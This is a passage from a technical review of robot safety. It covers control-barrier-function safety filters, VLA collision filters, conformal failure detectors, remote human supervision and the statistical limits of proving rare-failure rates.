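Storing every earlier network and recomputing its corrections would soon take too much computation, so Cheng trains a second network to approximate the sum of the corrections. Errors in this approximation don't affect safety, because the filter still checks the final action. With exact corrections and TRPO, an RL algorithm that limits the size of each policy change, there is a proven, fixed limit on how much the proposed policy's expected return can fall per update. This limit may not hold with the approximation.

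### Tests on a pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng combined the method with TRPO and with DDPG, and compared each combination with the algorithm alone. In the first test, a motor had to hold a simulated pendulum upright without letting it lean more than 1 radian (57 degrees). The filter's model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each.

The filtered pendulum never left the safe range during training, while TRPO and DDPG without the filter often let it swing far outside. At first the filtered pendulum stayed near the edge of the range, where the filter kept the policy's bad actions from pushing it out. By the end, the policy brought it upright and the filter made no corrections. The filtered versions also learned faster and more reliably, though TRPO and DDPG alone sometimes found equally good policies.

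The second test was a fully simulated version of the car-following task that Cheng also used for CORE-RL. The reward encouraged the learner's car to stay 3 m from its neighbours, and the filter enforced a minimum of 2 m. The filter's model ignored the car's drag and described the drivers in front and behind inaccurately. The cars still never came closer than 2 m with the filter, whereas almost all trials without it included collisions, even late in training.

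DDPG failed to learn a good driving policy in this test, with or without the filter, but the filtered car kept a safe distance from the others. The filter's protection therefore doesn't depend on successful learning or a well-designed reward. However, the test conditions suited the method, because the safe distance was easy to express as a formula, the car received exact measurements of the other cars, and the random disturbances were Gaussian, as the Gaussian process assumes.

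### A robot among moving agents

A wall stays where it is, but people and other robots move. In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) and in his thesis, Cheng uses a function that includes speed:

h = √(u(d − D)) − v

Here d is the distance to the other agent, D is the minimum distance, v is the closing speed, and u is the acceleration the robot can achieve in any direction. If the robot can accelerate at 4 m/s² and the other agent is 1 m beyond the minimum distance, h is zero at a closing speed of 2 m/s, and any faster approach is unsafe.

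The nominal filter treats its predictions of how the other agents will move as exact. The robust filter uses a Gaussian process to estimate how wrong its predictions may be, including how errors in different directions are correlated. It encloses the likely errors in a box and chooses an action that satisfies the CBF condition for every error in the box. Cheng also rewrites this problem as a quadratic program so that the robot can solve it while moving.

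He tested both filters in the same 1,000 randomized simulations, in which the robot had to reach a goal among 3 to 12 other agents. About half of these agents headed straight for their own goals without trying to avoid collisions, and the rest avoided them to varying degrees. The robot collided in 15.0% of trials with the nominal filter and in 1.5% with the robust one.

The robust filter made the robot barely more cautious. In trials without a collision, its average margin was 7.4, compared with 7.3 for the nominal filter. Still, a robot that crossed such a crowd 100 times a day would collide more than once a day on average. Cheng also tuned the Gaussian process on simulated interactions between agents of this kind, so the result is weak evidence about crowds of real people.

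### Reachability and predictive filters

Finding a valid function h is often difficult. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one from the robot's dynamics. It works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force the robot into them. It excludes only these states, since all others are safe. However, the method requires a lot of computation. With ten values for each joint's position and ten for its speed, a seven-joint arm has 100 trillion states to check. Cheng notes that the amount of computation also rules the method out for large groups of agents.

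Before allowing an action, a predictive filter searches for a plan that would bring the robot to a safe state afterwards, for example by braking to a stop. If it finds none, the robot follows the backup plan from the previous step. This method doesn't need a function that covers every state, but the robot has to solve a planning problem at each step, and the plan's reliability depends on the accuracy of the model used to make it.

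### Filters around vision-language-action models

In Cheng's simulations, the filter received the exact positions of the cars and agents. A filter for a VLA has to detect obstacles in camera images. It must also identify which object the robot is supposed to touch, because a filter that kept the gripper away from everything would prevent the robot from picking anything up.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model takes the instruction and an image of the scene and identifies the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The software encloses the carton in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another, and h measures the gap between them. The CBF calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds per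 step.

The team also built SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. Across 1,600 simulated episodes, π₀.₅ avoided collisions 17.1% of the time alone and 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered policy often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked its view of the target.

On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour around an obstacle can move the arm into positions rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusual heights. The policy may then behave erratically and fail to return to its task. A filter can therefore prevent a collision but still cause the compounding error that makes imitation learning fragile.

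AEGIS measures the obstacle's position only once. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the obstacle moves. Its filter, KNOWS, tracks all the objects in the scene at every step. It identifies the object the robot is reaching for from a signal inside π₀.₅ that shows which part of the image the model is attending to, and it treats all other objects as obstacles. The table gives the share of SafeLIBERO episodes with a collision, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

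| Filter | Stationary obstacle | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Obstacle's position measured once, at the start | 21% | 71% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

The filter that assumed a fixed obstacle position did slightly better on stationary obstacles, partly because the simulator gave it the exact position. This filter was almost useless once the obstacle moved. The moving obstacles in this test travelled for only a second and a half before stopping.

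AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the hand, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and updates the hazard's position every five steps. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, and episodes in which the robot finished its task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

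The most complete protection so far is the filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026). It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth cameras, then solves Poisson's equation over the free space, with a value of zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution resembles a membrane fastened at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. It is positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as h for obstacles of any shape.

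To protect the whole arm, the filter applies the CBF condition to points spread over its surface and enlarges the obstacles to allow for the gaps between the points. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points around the held object to keep it from hitting obstacles. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%, and π₀.₅ completed more tasks with it than without it. The filter also ran on a real arm, with moving obstacles and people reaching into the workspace.

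The set-ups differ too much to rank all these filters by their scores. With the last filter, about one episode in eleven still included a collision. The benchmark places obstacles in the robot's way, so a robot on an uncluttered table would collide less often, with or without a filter.

### Why filtered robots still collide

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the hand from touching the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the software has identified the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to cases where these assumptions failed. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector got the object's position wrong. The software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray measurements, which can make the obstacle look smaller than it is. Some other collisions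 involved parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

Agarwal lists further gaps between theory and practice: the hazard moves between position updates, the robot holds each command for a whole step, and the arm's joints don't move exactly as the filter predicts. Agarwal therefore presents the lower collision rate as an experimental result, not a guarantee. Wilkinson and colleagues keep a formal guarantee, but it holds only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is, the arm follows its commands closely, and a held object doesn't slip in the gripper.

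Designers also disagree about what to do when the calculation finds no safe action. KNOWS stops the robot. Agarwal's current version carries out the policy's original action and records the event, so the protection can disappear when it is most needed. Stopping is usually better for an arm over a table, but it is a poor choice for a robot balancing on two legs or an arm in the path of a moving object.

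### Harms that have no formula

The methods so far need an estimate of the state, a model of the motion and a mathematical description of the harm. Engineers can make up for errors in the first two with safety margins, though these slow the robot. Some harms, however, are hard to describe mathematically. "Keep 10 cm away from the lamp" translates directly into a function h, but "do not spill hot water" doesn't, because a camera and joint sensors detect a spill only after it has happened.

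Engineers can often replace a rule such as "don't spill the water" with a measurable limit. Suppose a robot carries an upright mug with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim. When the mug accelerates sideways at a steady rate a, the water at the edge rises by about 4 cm × a/g, where g is 9.81 m/s². The water reaches the rim at roughly 2.5 m/s², so a filter that keeps the mug upright and limits its acceleration to 2 m/s² would prevent spills caused by steady sideways acceleration.

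But the limit depends on how full the mug is, which the robot may be unable to see, and the formula leaves out sloshing. A bowl of soup would need different numbers, and a bag of flour with a hole in it would need a different formula. A household contains far more such harms than anyone could write down in advance.

Language models could do some of this work. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a language model translates safety rules from ordinary words into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "never move the mug over a person while it is hot". This makes the rules precise enough for software to check. However, the robot still has to recognise which mug is hot and where the person is, and AEGIS's remaining collisions show how often recognition can fail, even for a milk carton.

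A third option is to learn the description of harm from examples. Some researchers train a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's sensors will show after each action, and apply reachability to the network's internal representation of the scene. Such a filter could learn to recognise a coming spill without a formula. Wilkinson and colleagues object that the filter's behaviour depends on the learned model's accuracy, so it offers no independent guarantee in situations the model has not seen. The filter also needs examples of spills, which was part of the problem with penalties, although a developer can collect these examples with cold water or in simulation.

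These replies only partly answer the objection. The formulas for collisions and excessive speed are simple, and factories already use certified functions to limit both. For spills and other harms that depend on what an object is or contains, a filter protects people only to the extent that the substitute rule or learned model matches the real danger.

Even when a simple formula can define a harm, preventing it can conflict with the task. Agarwal restricts the method to objects that the robot should never touch. A robot that hands someone a mug has to bring it close to the person's fingers, so a fixed minimum distance from people would make the handover impossible. The filter would need to permit slow, gentle contact with the hand but not with the face, and to tell the two apart reliably.

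## Detecting failures and handing over to people

A failure detector checks whether the robot is failing at its task while the policy runs, for example when the gripper keeps closing beside the cup it should pick up. A safety filter can keep the arm from hitting a glass, but it does not detect this kind of failure. At each step, the detector computes a score that should be high when the robot is failing. If the score passes a threshold, the robot stops, tries again or calls a person.

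Some detectors score how much the current images and joint readings differ from the training data. Others use the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes on the way from image to action. If a policy generates its actions from random numbers, the software can also sample several plans for the same moment and check how much they differ, but this can be slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, STAC, which took 1.45 seconds to sample 256 plans at each step. The paper's own score took about 0.04 seconds.

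### Setting the threshold

Many recent detectors set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a record of past scores. Suppose a developer has 99 successful rollouts that were not used to train the detector. The developer records the highest score in each rollout. To limit false alarms to 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 scores.

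If the next successful rollout resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The rollout sets off an alarm only if that score lands in the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. This is an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts the developer might have collected. For one particular set, the true rate will typically be between 3% and 7%.

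With n rollouts and a limit α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For α = 5%, this requires at least 19 rollouts. In several of their tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 rollouts for this step, too few for the formal guarantee.

A single threshold for the whole task can be too crude, because scores may rise at difficult moments, such as a grasp, even when nothing is wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time. They average the scores of one group of successful rollouts at each step, then find the most that each rollout in a second group exceeds that average. The threshold at each step is the average plus a margin that 95% of the second group stay within.

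The guarantee depends on new successes resembling the old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Retraining the policy can violate this assumption, and so can moving the robot to a new kitchen, where unfamiliar images may raise the scores even when the robot is doing well.

The limit also applies only to false alarms. The calibration used no failed rollouts, so it gives no information about how they score. A detector that raised an alarm in a random 5% of rollouts would meet the limit but miss 95% of the failures.

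### Detectors for learned policies

Xu and colleagues train their failure detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. Its best-performing score comes from a network trained to turn familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The network usually turns an unfamiliar observation into a value that is improbably large for such noise, and the size of that value is the score.

They tested it on four simulated tasks, such as putting a nut on a peg, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Guessing would give 50%. These averages use whichever score did best in each test, so a developer who had to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

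Changed conditions caused many false alarms on the real robot. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, most versions of the detector did worse with the old threshold, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a robot that has just arrived in a new home has no such runs to use.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built a failure detector for VLAs that is meant to work even on tasks it was not trained on. The detector is a small network trained on successful and failed rollouts to predict failure from the VLA's internal features. On unfamiliar tasks, it gave a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success 78% of the time in simulation but only 64% on a real arm, compared with 87% for familiar tasks on that arm. With thresholds set on familiar tasks, false alarms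 on unfamiliar ones exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. A successor, *SAFECAST* (2026), changes the training and calibration data to cope with such shifts between tasks.

Different scores also detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combined two of them. One detected failures well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, and the other when it repeated an action in an endless loop. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

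Simulated tests can overstate how well a failure detector works. A simulator often ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run until the time limit, so elapsed time alone can separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by comparing rollouts of the same task at the same elapsed time.

### How early the alarm comes

A failure alarm is of little use if it comes after the damage is done. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the best of several monitors detected 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successes. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. On a task with cups, the best monitor detected 8 of 14 failures, including all six that happened on the second cup but none of the four that happened on the first. The samples are small, so 8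 of 11 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 94%.

Lead time also depends on when the failure is considered to have started. Gu and colleagues' annotators marked a frozen robot as failing only after it had been stuck for a few seconds, so an alarm at the moment it froze would count as early. In one simulated test, their detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected a difficult scene rather than a mistake.

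Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector on the part of each failed rollout before things went wrong. They measured the share of failures it caught by the time the failure became apparent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On a real robot, this share was 48% for familiar tasks and 26% for unfamiliar ones. An alarm that went off at random at the start of a rollout would average 20%, so the detector was barely better than chance on unfamiliar tasks.

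The same team addressed the one-sided guarantee with a method that checks each candidate threshold against both failed and successful rollouts. It accepts a threshold only if, with 90% confidence, the threshold meets both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. If no threshold meets both requirements, the method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, even with false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, far looser than the usual 5%. In every run that produced a threshold, both requirements held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these runs, depending on the target.

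### Whether the alarm is worth acting on

With limits on both kinds of error, a developer can work out how often an alarm is genuine. If a share π of rollouts fail, and the detector flags a share d of the failures and f of the successes, then

P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of rollouts, and a detector catches 80% of those failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of successful rollouts. Then 64% of its alarms are correct. If the robot improves until it fails in only 1% of rollouts, only 14% of the same detector's alarms are correct. As the policy improves, the detector must therefore become much more accurate to keep its alarms equally reliable.

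Even a correct alarm may not prevent a failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved simulated rollouts at regular intervals and restarted them from each point to see what could still succeed. Of 66 failures by one VLA, only 14 contained any point from which letting the policy continue had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. A fixed recovery movement, in which the arm paused, let go of what it held and backed away, raised this number to 33. The same movement made outcomes worse for a deliberately weakened version of the policy.

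The team also calculated when stopping an attempt and restarting is worthwhile. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. The policy failed in 13.7% of attempts, or about once for every 6.3 successes. Stopping a doomed attempt immediately avoids the penalty of about 0.23 for letting it run until time is up. Stopping a good attempt adds about 1.3, for the reset and the work of getting back to a success. Even if a detector catches every failure immediately, using it is therefore worthwhile only if it raises false alarms in less than about 2.8% of successful attempts (0.23/(6.3 × 1.3)). A detector modelled on SAFE, with its threshold set for 5%, raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful attempts.

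None of the detectors was shown to save time with the two strong policies, and time was all an alarm could save, because every failure in this study was a timeout. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate would rise from 2.8% to about 13%. Detectors are therefore most valuable where failures cause damage, provided that the alarms come early enough to prevent it.

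### Asking before acting

Some failures begin with an unclear instruction, and the robot can avoid these by asking first. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when there is more than one bowl. The wrong choice could damage the microwave or start a fire.

KnowNo uses a language model to propose possible next actions and conformal prediction to decide which of them remain plausible. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several do. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5, the metal bowl 0.4 and a plate 0.1, and calibration has set the cut-off at 0.2. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use.

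KnowNo is calibrated on situations where the right action is known, so its guarantee limits mistakes rather than false alarms. The set of plausible actions contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the set includes more actions and the robot asks more questions. As with the detectors, the guarantee weakens when new situations differ from those used for calibration. It also does not cover failures in carrying out the chosen action, such as dropping the right bowl.

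FAIL-Detect and SAFE later applied conformal prediction to the movements. Some recent systems also send the request for help to another model before involving a person. In Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstrations, an alarm paused the VLA, corrective software moved the arm towards the right object or place, and the VLA resumed. Podolinsky and colleagues showed individual successes but did not systematically evaluate how often these corrections work.

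### How many robots one person can supervise

Some commercial robots already get remote help from people. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes two customers, the laundry-folding company Weave and the order-packing company Ultra, whose remote staff step in when a robot struggles. Their corrections can also become training data.

Handing over to a person works well for an arm at a packing table, which can stop and wait. A person who has been looking after other robots first has to open the camera feed and understand what has happened. A glass that slips off a 75 cm table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, too soon for that person to step in, and even a two-second warning leaves too little time for a phone call. The robot has to reach a safe state on its own, and the person can then solve the problem without time pressure.

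Remote supervision saves labour only if calls are rare. If a robot works for an average of w minutes between calls and each call takes h minutes, it needs the operator for h minutes out of every w + h. One operator can therefore serve at most (w + h)/h robots. With a call every 30 minutes of work and 3 minutes per call, the limit is 11.

In practice the number is lower, because calls sometimes coincide and robots have to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model in which calls arrive at random times and vary randomly in length around 3 minutes.

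| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Time each robot spends working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 1.4 minutes | 87% |
| 8 | 66% | 3.3 minutes | 83% |
| 10 | 79% | 5.2 minutes | 79% |
| 15 | 96% | 13.7 minutes | 64% |

False alarms can use up most of the operator's time. The detector described above catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of successes. If a robot does a 40-second task 90 times per hour of operation and fails 1% of the time, the detector will raise an average of 0.7 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones in that hour. If each alarm takes the operator 3 minutes to handle, and the robot stops during that time, one operator can serve fewer than five such robots, compared with almost 29 if there were no false alarms. If the operator can dismiss a false alarm in 30 seconds, the limit is about 15.

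The calculation leaves out missed failures, which produce no call. It also treats calls as independent, but a software update or a new type of packaging could make every robot in a warehouse call at once, overwhelming an operator who is busy half the time on an ordinary day.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

A walking humanoid balances by constantly moving. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and its motors go limp, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds once it starts to fall. Freezing its joints mid-step can also make it topple. To stop safely, it has to either finish the step, bring both feet under its body and keep balancing, or lower itself to the floor. If it is carrying a pan of hot oil, it first needs somewhere to put the pan.

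Stopping is therefore a skill that can itself fail, and the detector has to catch the problem early enough for the robot to stop without falling. A separate balance controller lets the robot switch off a failing arm policy and still stand. If the balance controller itself is failing, a remote operator can't take over in time, because a delay of a few tenths of a second is enough to make a fall unavoidable.

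One way to avoid a sudden handover is to have a person watching from the start. Market Business News reports that owners of NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, will be able to schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. The expert already knows what the robot is doing when something goes wrong, and can step in before it grasps something badly. But an expert watching one robot closely can't look after ten others, and the household has to let a stranger see inside its home.

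## Why rare failures are hard to predict or rule out

Filters, failure detectors and human operators can all make accidents rarer. A developer who wants a robot to work among people also has to show how rare accidents have become. This gets harder as the robot improves, because there are fewer accidents to count.

### Safety thresholds as waiting times

Dividing the length of a planning period by Cheng's safety threshold δ gives the average time between violations. Cheng looked up the lowest thresholds researchers had used with different models of how people move. The table converts these thresholds to average times between violations for Cheng's two-second planning period.

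| δ | Average time between violations | Where the threshold comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 seconds | Bayesian neural networks, quantile regression |
| 0.01 | 3.3 minutes | Noisy rational models, hidden Markov models, scenario optimization |
| 0.001 | 33 minutes | Gaussian processes, motion models with Gaussian noise |
| 10⁻⁶ | 23 days | No published method |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 years | Human drivers, who do at least this well by Cheng's estimate |

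Some of these models assume that the uncertainty follows a particular distribution. Gaussian processes, which also supply the margins in Cheng's safety filters, assume a bell curve. Noisy rational models assume that people usually choose what is best for them. Hidden Markov models infer which of a few intentions a person has. Quantile regression and scenario optimization draw a boundary around recorded movements without assuming a distribution.

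A guarantee with δ = 0.001 only limits violations to about one every half hour. The robot may do much better, but the guarantee is no evidence that it does. Cheng's estimate for human drivers is at least 100,000 times stricter than this limit.

### Predicting drivers on German motorways

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested whether such models could reach lower thresholds. They used highD, a dataset of car movements that drones recorded from above German motorways. For each ten-second recording in the test set, they took these steps:

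1. Treat the first two seconds and the surrounding traffic as the situation, and the remaining eight seconds as the driver's action.
2. Find training recordings with similar traffic in which the car stayed within two feet (60 cm) of the test car's path for the first two seconds.
3. Fit the model to these recordings and compute a tube around the predicted path that the driver should leave with probability δ.
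4. Check whether the test car leaves the tube within the next two seconds, after which a robot would have made a new plan.

The test favoured the models in two ways. Every test situation had close matches in the training data, so the models were never tested on unfamiliar ones. The team also gave the models the lane each driver was heading for, which a real car would have to predict.

The Gaussian model was roughly accurate down to a δ of about 0.01 and highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians, which can represent a driver who might do one of several things, were no better at low δ. The tubes also became too wide to be useful. At five standard deviations, the tube around a car keeping to its lane extended into the neighbouring lanes, because drivers occasionally swerve, so a robot that stayed out of the tube could hardly drive alongside another car.

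To find out why the Gaussian model failed, the team fitted it to 10,000 artificial points and tested it on 10 million more. The predictions were accurate when the points came from a Gaussian distribution. After the team mixed in unevenly distributed noise, points fell outside the boundary more than ten times as often as predicted at low δ. More training data did not help because the model had the wrong shape.

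Quantile regression avoids this problem by drawing the smallest tube that contains a fraction 1 − δ of the recorded paths. It beat the Gaussian model for δ above 0.1 but quickly became unreliable below that. With 10,000 recorded paths and a δ of 10⁻⁶, the tube should leave out a hundredth of a path, so the data can't determine where its edge belongs.

Speed is also a practical problem for generative models, which produce random examples of what a driver might do next. Sampling 10⁸ futures at a millisecond each takes more than a day. Cheng expects computation to get faster, and is more concerned that the samples aren't guaranteed to include rare behaviour at the right rate.

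### From the motorway data to trillions of kilometres

Cheng and his co-authors then measured how much more data would help quantile regression. For training sets of different sizes, they found the smallest δ at which the predicted and observed numbers of departures from the tube agreed within a fixed factor. The amount of data needed was proportional to 1/δ (r² of about 0.995), so halving δ takes twice as much data. If the trend continues down to a δ of 10⁻⁸, a developer would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

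The projection goes far beyond the thresholds that the motorway data could test, so the exact distance is very uncertain. But a theoretical result supports the trend. Deciding which movements belong inside a tube is a classification problem, and Cheng cites a lower limit on the number of examples that such problems require:

N ≥ constant × [ (1/δ) ln(1/δ) + VCdim/δ ]

VCdim, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures a model's flexibility as the largest number of points that the model can divide into two groups in every possible way. For a straight line in a plane, it is 3. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the first term is about 1.8 billion examples, and a model with a VC dimension of 1,000 adds 100 billion.

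Cheng's formula uses δ for two different quantities. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the original theorem in 1989 in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. Their theorem has separate parameters for the learner's error rate and the probability that learning fails. If a developer accepts a 5% chance that learning fails, the logarithm falls from 18 to 3. The factor 1/δ remains, so the correction makes little difference to the argument.

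### How fundamental the limit is

Cheng concludes that the limit is fundamental, because no other way of computing such tubes could need less data as δ shrinks. He also argues intuitively that a learner needs about a million examples to see a one-in-a-million event once, and many more to predict it reliably. His conclusion is right for a learner that assumes nothing about rare behaviour, but there are several ways a robot might need less data.

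The theorem covers the worst case over all possible distributions, so a correct assumption about the distribution's shape can greatly reduce the data needed. In Cheng's artificial test, 10,000 points were enough when the Gaussian assumption was true. But nobody knows the correct shape for human drivers, and checking a proposed one at a probability of 10⁻⁸ would require the rare events that are missing from the data.

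A designer can also derive a very wide tube from physical limits, such as how hard a car can brake and turn. This tube requires almost no data on behaviour and is correct as long as the limits are. But a robot that avoided everywhere its neighbours could physically go would hardly move in traffic.

A car can also leave the tube without colliding. Suppose only one departure in 1,000 ends in a crash, because otherwise one of the drivers brakes or the swerving car misses. A tube with δ = 10⁻⁵ would then be enough for a crash rate of 10⁻⁸, and the projected data requirement would fall from trillions of kilometres to billions. Emergency braking can also be a better backup for a poor predictor than a second predictor, because it reacts to what the other car is doing instead of predicting it.

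Data is also scarce outside driving. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) names the lack of large, reliable datasets as a remaining problem for probabilistic models of people who work beside robots. It proposes that companies pool their logs into a separate dataset for each field, such as industrial assembly or service robots. If 100 companies with equally large logs did this, Cheng's trend implies that the smallest accurate δ would fall by a factor of 100, for example from 0.01 to 10⁻⁴.

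### How many trials a safety claim takes

A developer can test the whole robot instead of predicting people's behaviour. If the robot fails with probability p per trial and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

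GEN-1's record of packing 1,800 blocks in a row without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.17%, or one block in 600. This bound assumes that the trials were independent and that Generalist didn't pick the run because it went well. The table shows how much testing it would take to establish lower rates for a robot that does one 40-second task after another.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time for one robot |
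|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 33 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 380 years |

A hundred robots could finish the 3 million trials in two weeks, but many of the conditions would be the same across trials. If low winter sun blinds the cameras, two weeks of trials in June won't reveal it, however many robots take part. The developer also has to restart the trials for each new version of the policy, unless they can show that the old results still apply.

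To be likely to pass such a test, a robot must have a failure rate far below the limit. A robot whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing every trial without failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its rate has to be about 28 times lower than the limit. If the test allows one failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

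In Cheng's driving example, testing still takes much less driving than prediction. At 100 km/h, 300 million two-second periods add up to about 17 million kilometres, whereas accurate tubes would take trillions. This is because the test measures a single rate over all situations, while a predictor has to be accurate in each kind of situation separately. A fleet of cars could therefore show that the whole system is safe enough even if nobody could show the same for the predictor. However, the cars would have to drive those kilometres first, and the result would apply only to similar roads and traffic.

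### Telling a 90% policy from a 95% policy

Even comparing two policies can take many trials. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 95%, a standard test needs about 430 trials of each to detect the difference with 80% probability. Distinguishing 99% from 99.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each. In both cases, one policy fails half as often as the other, but the second comparison needs about eleven times as many trials because failures are rarer.

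According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), researchers can typically run only about 10 or 50 trials, because testing takes a lot of human work and the policies run slowly. With ten trials each, the 95% policy scores higher less than half the time. The policies tie in about 35% of comparisons, and the worse policy scores higher in about 18%.

If researchers run 50 more trials because the first 50 were inconclusive, an ordinary test will produce false discoveries more often. For example, applying a 5% test at five evenly spaced points to two equally good policies will find a difference about 14% of the time. The 2025 paper's method keeps the false-discovery rate below a chosen limit even when researchers check results as they come in and decide whether to continue. It stops early when the difference is large and saves the most trials in the hardest comparisons.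 In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated rollouts.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also aims to compare policies rigorously with fewer trials, by using more information than whether each attempt succeeded. For example, if two policies both fail to hang up a mug, a finer score can record that one reached the hook and the other never picked up the mug.

Another problem with tests in a single laboratory is that the developer often chooses the tasks. *RoboArena* (2025) lets a network of evaluators at different sites choose them instead. The evaluators run pairs of policies and report which they prefer, and software combines these preferences into a ranking. With more than 600 real-robot episodes across seven policies, the ranking was more accurate than conventional tests at one site. But a ranking shows only which policy is better, and even the best of the seven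 might fail too often to be useful.

According to *X2Real* (2026), the number of robots and test environments remains the limit on real-robot evaluation, even with distributed testing and software that resets the scene and detects success. *ScaleEvals* (2026) tries to avoid resets by letting the robot play on its own. These methods can make hundreds or thousands of trials practical, but supporting a claim of one failure in a million requires a different kind of evidence.

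### Guarantees for unfamiliar environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, asked what success in a set of training environments proves about new ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their method learns a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws its policy from it. A standard bound of this type is

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √( [KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

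N is the number of training environments, and δ is now the probability that the guarantee is wrong. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned distribution is from one that the designer fixed before training. It penalizes fitting the training environments too closely. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and KL = 5, the square root is about 0.083. A robot that collides in 4% of its training environments would then be guaranteed to collide in at most 12.3% of new ones.

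Majumdar et al. trained a simulated ground robot in 1,000 obstacle fields and guaranteed that it would cross at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision. For grasping, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%. A real drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, which is consistent with the guarantee, though 20 trials are too few to test it closely.

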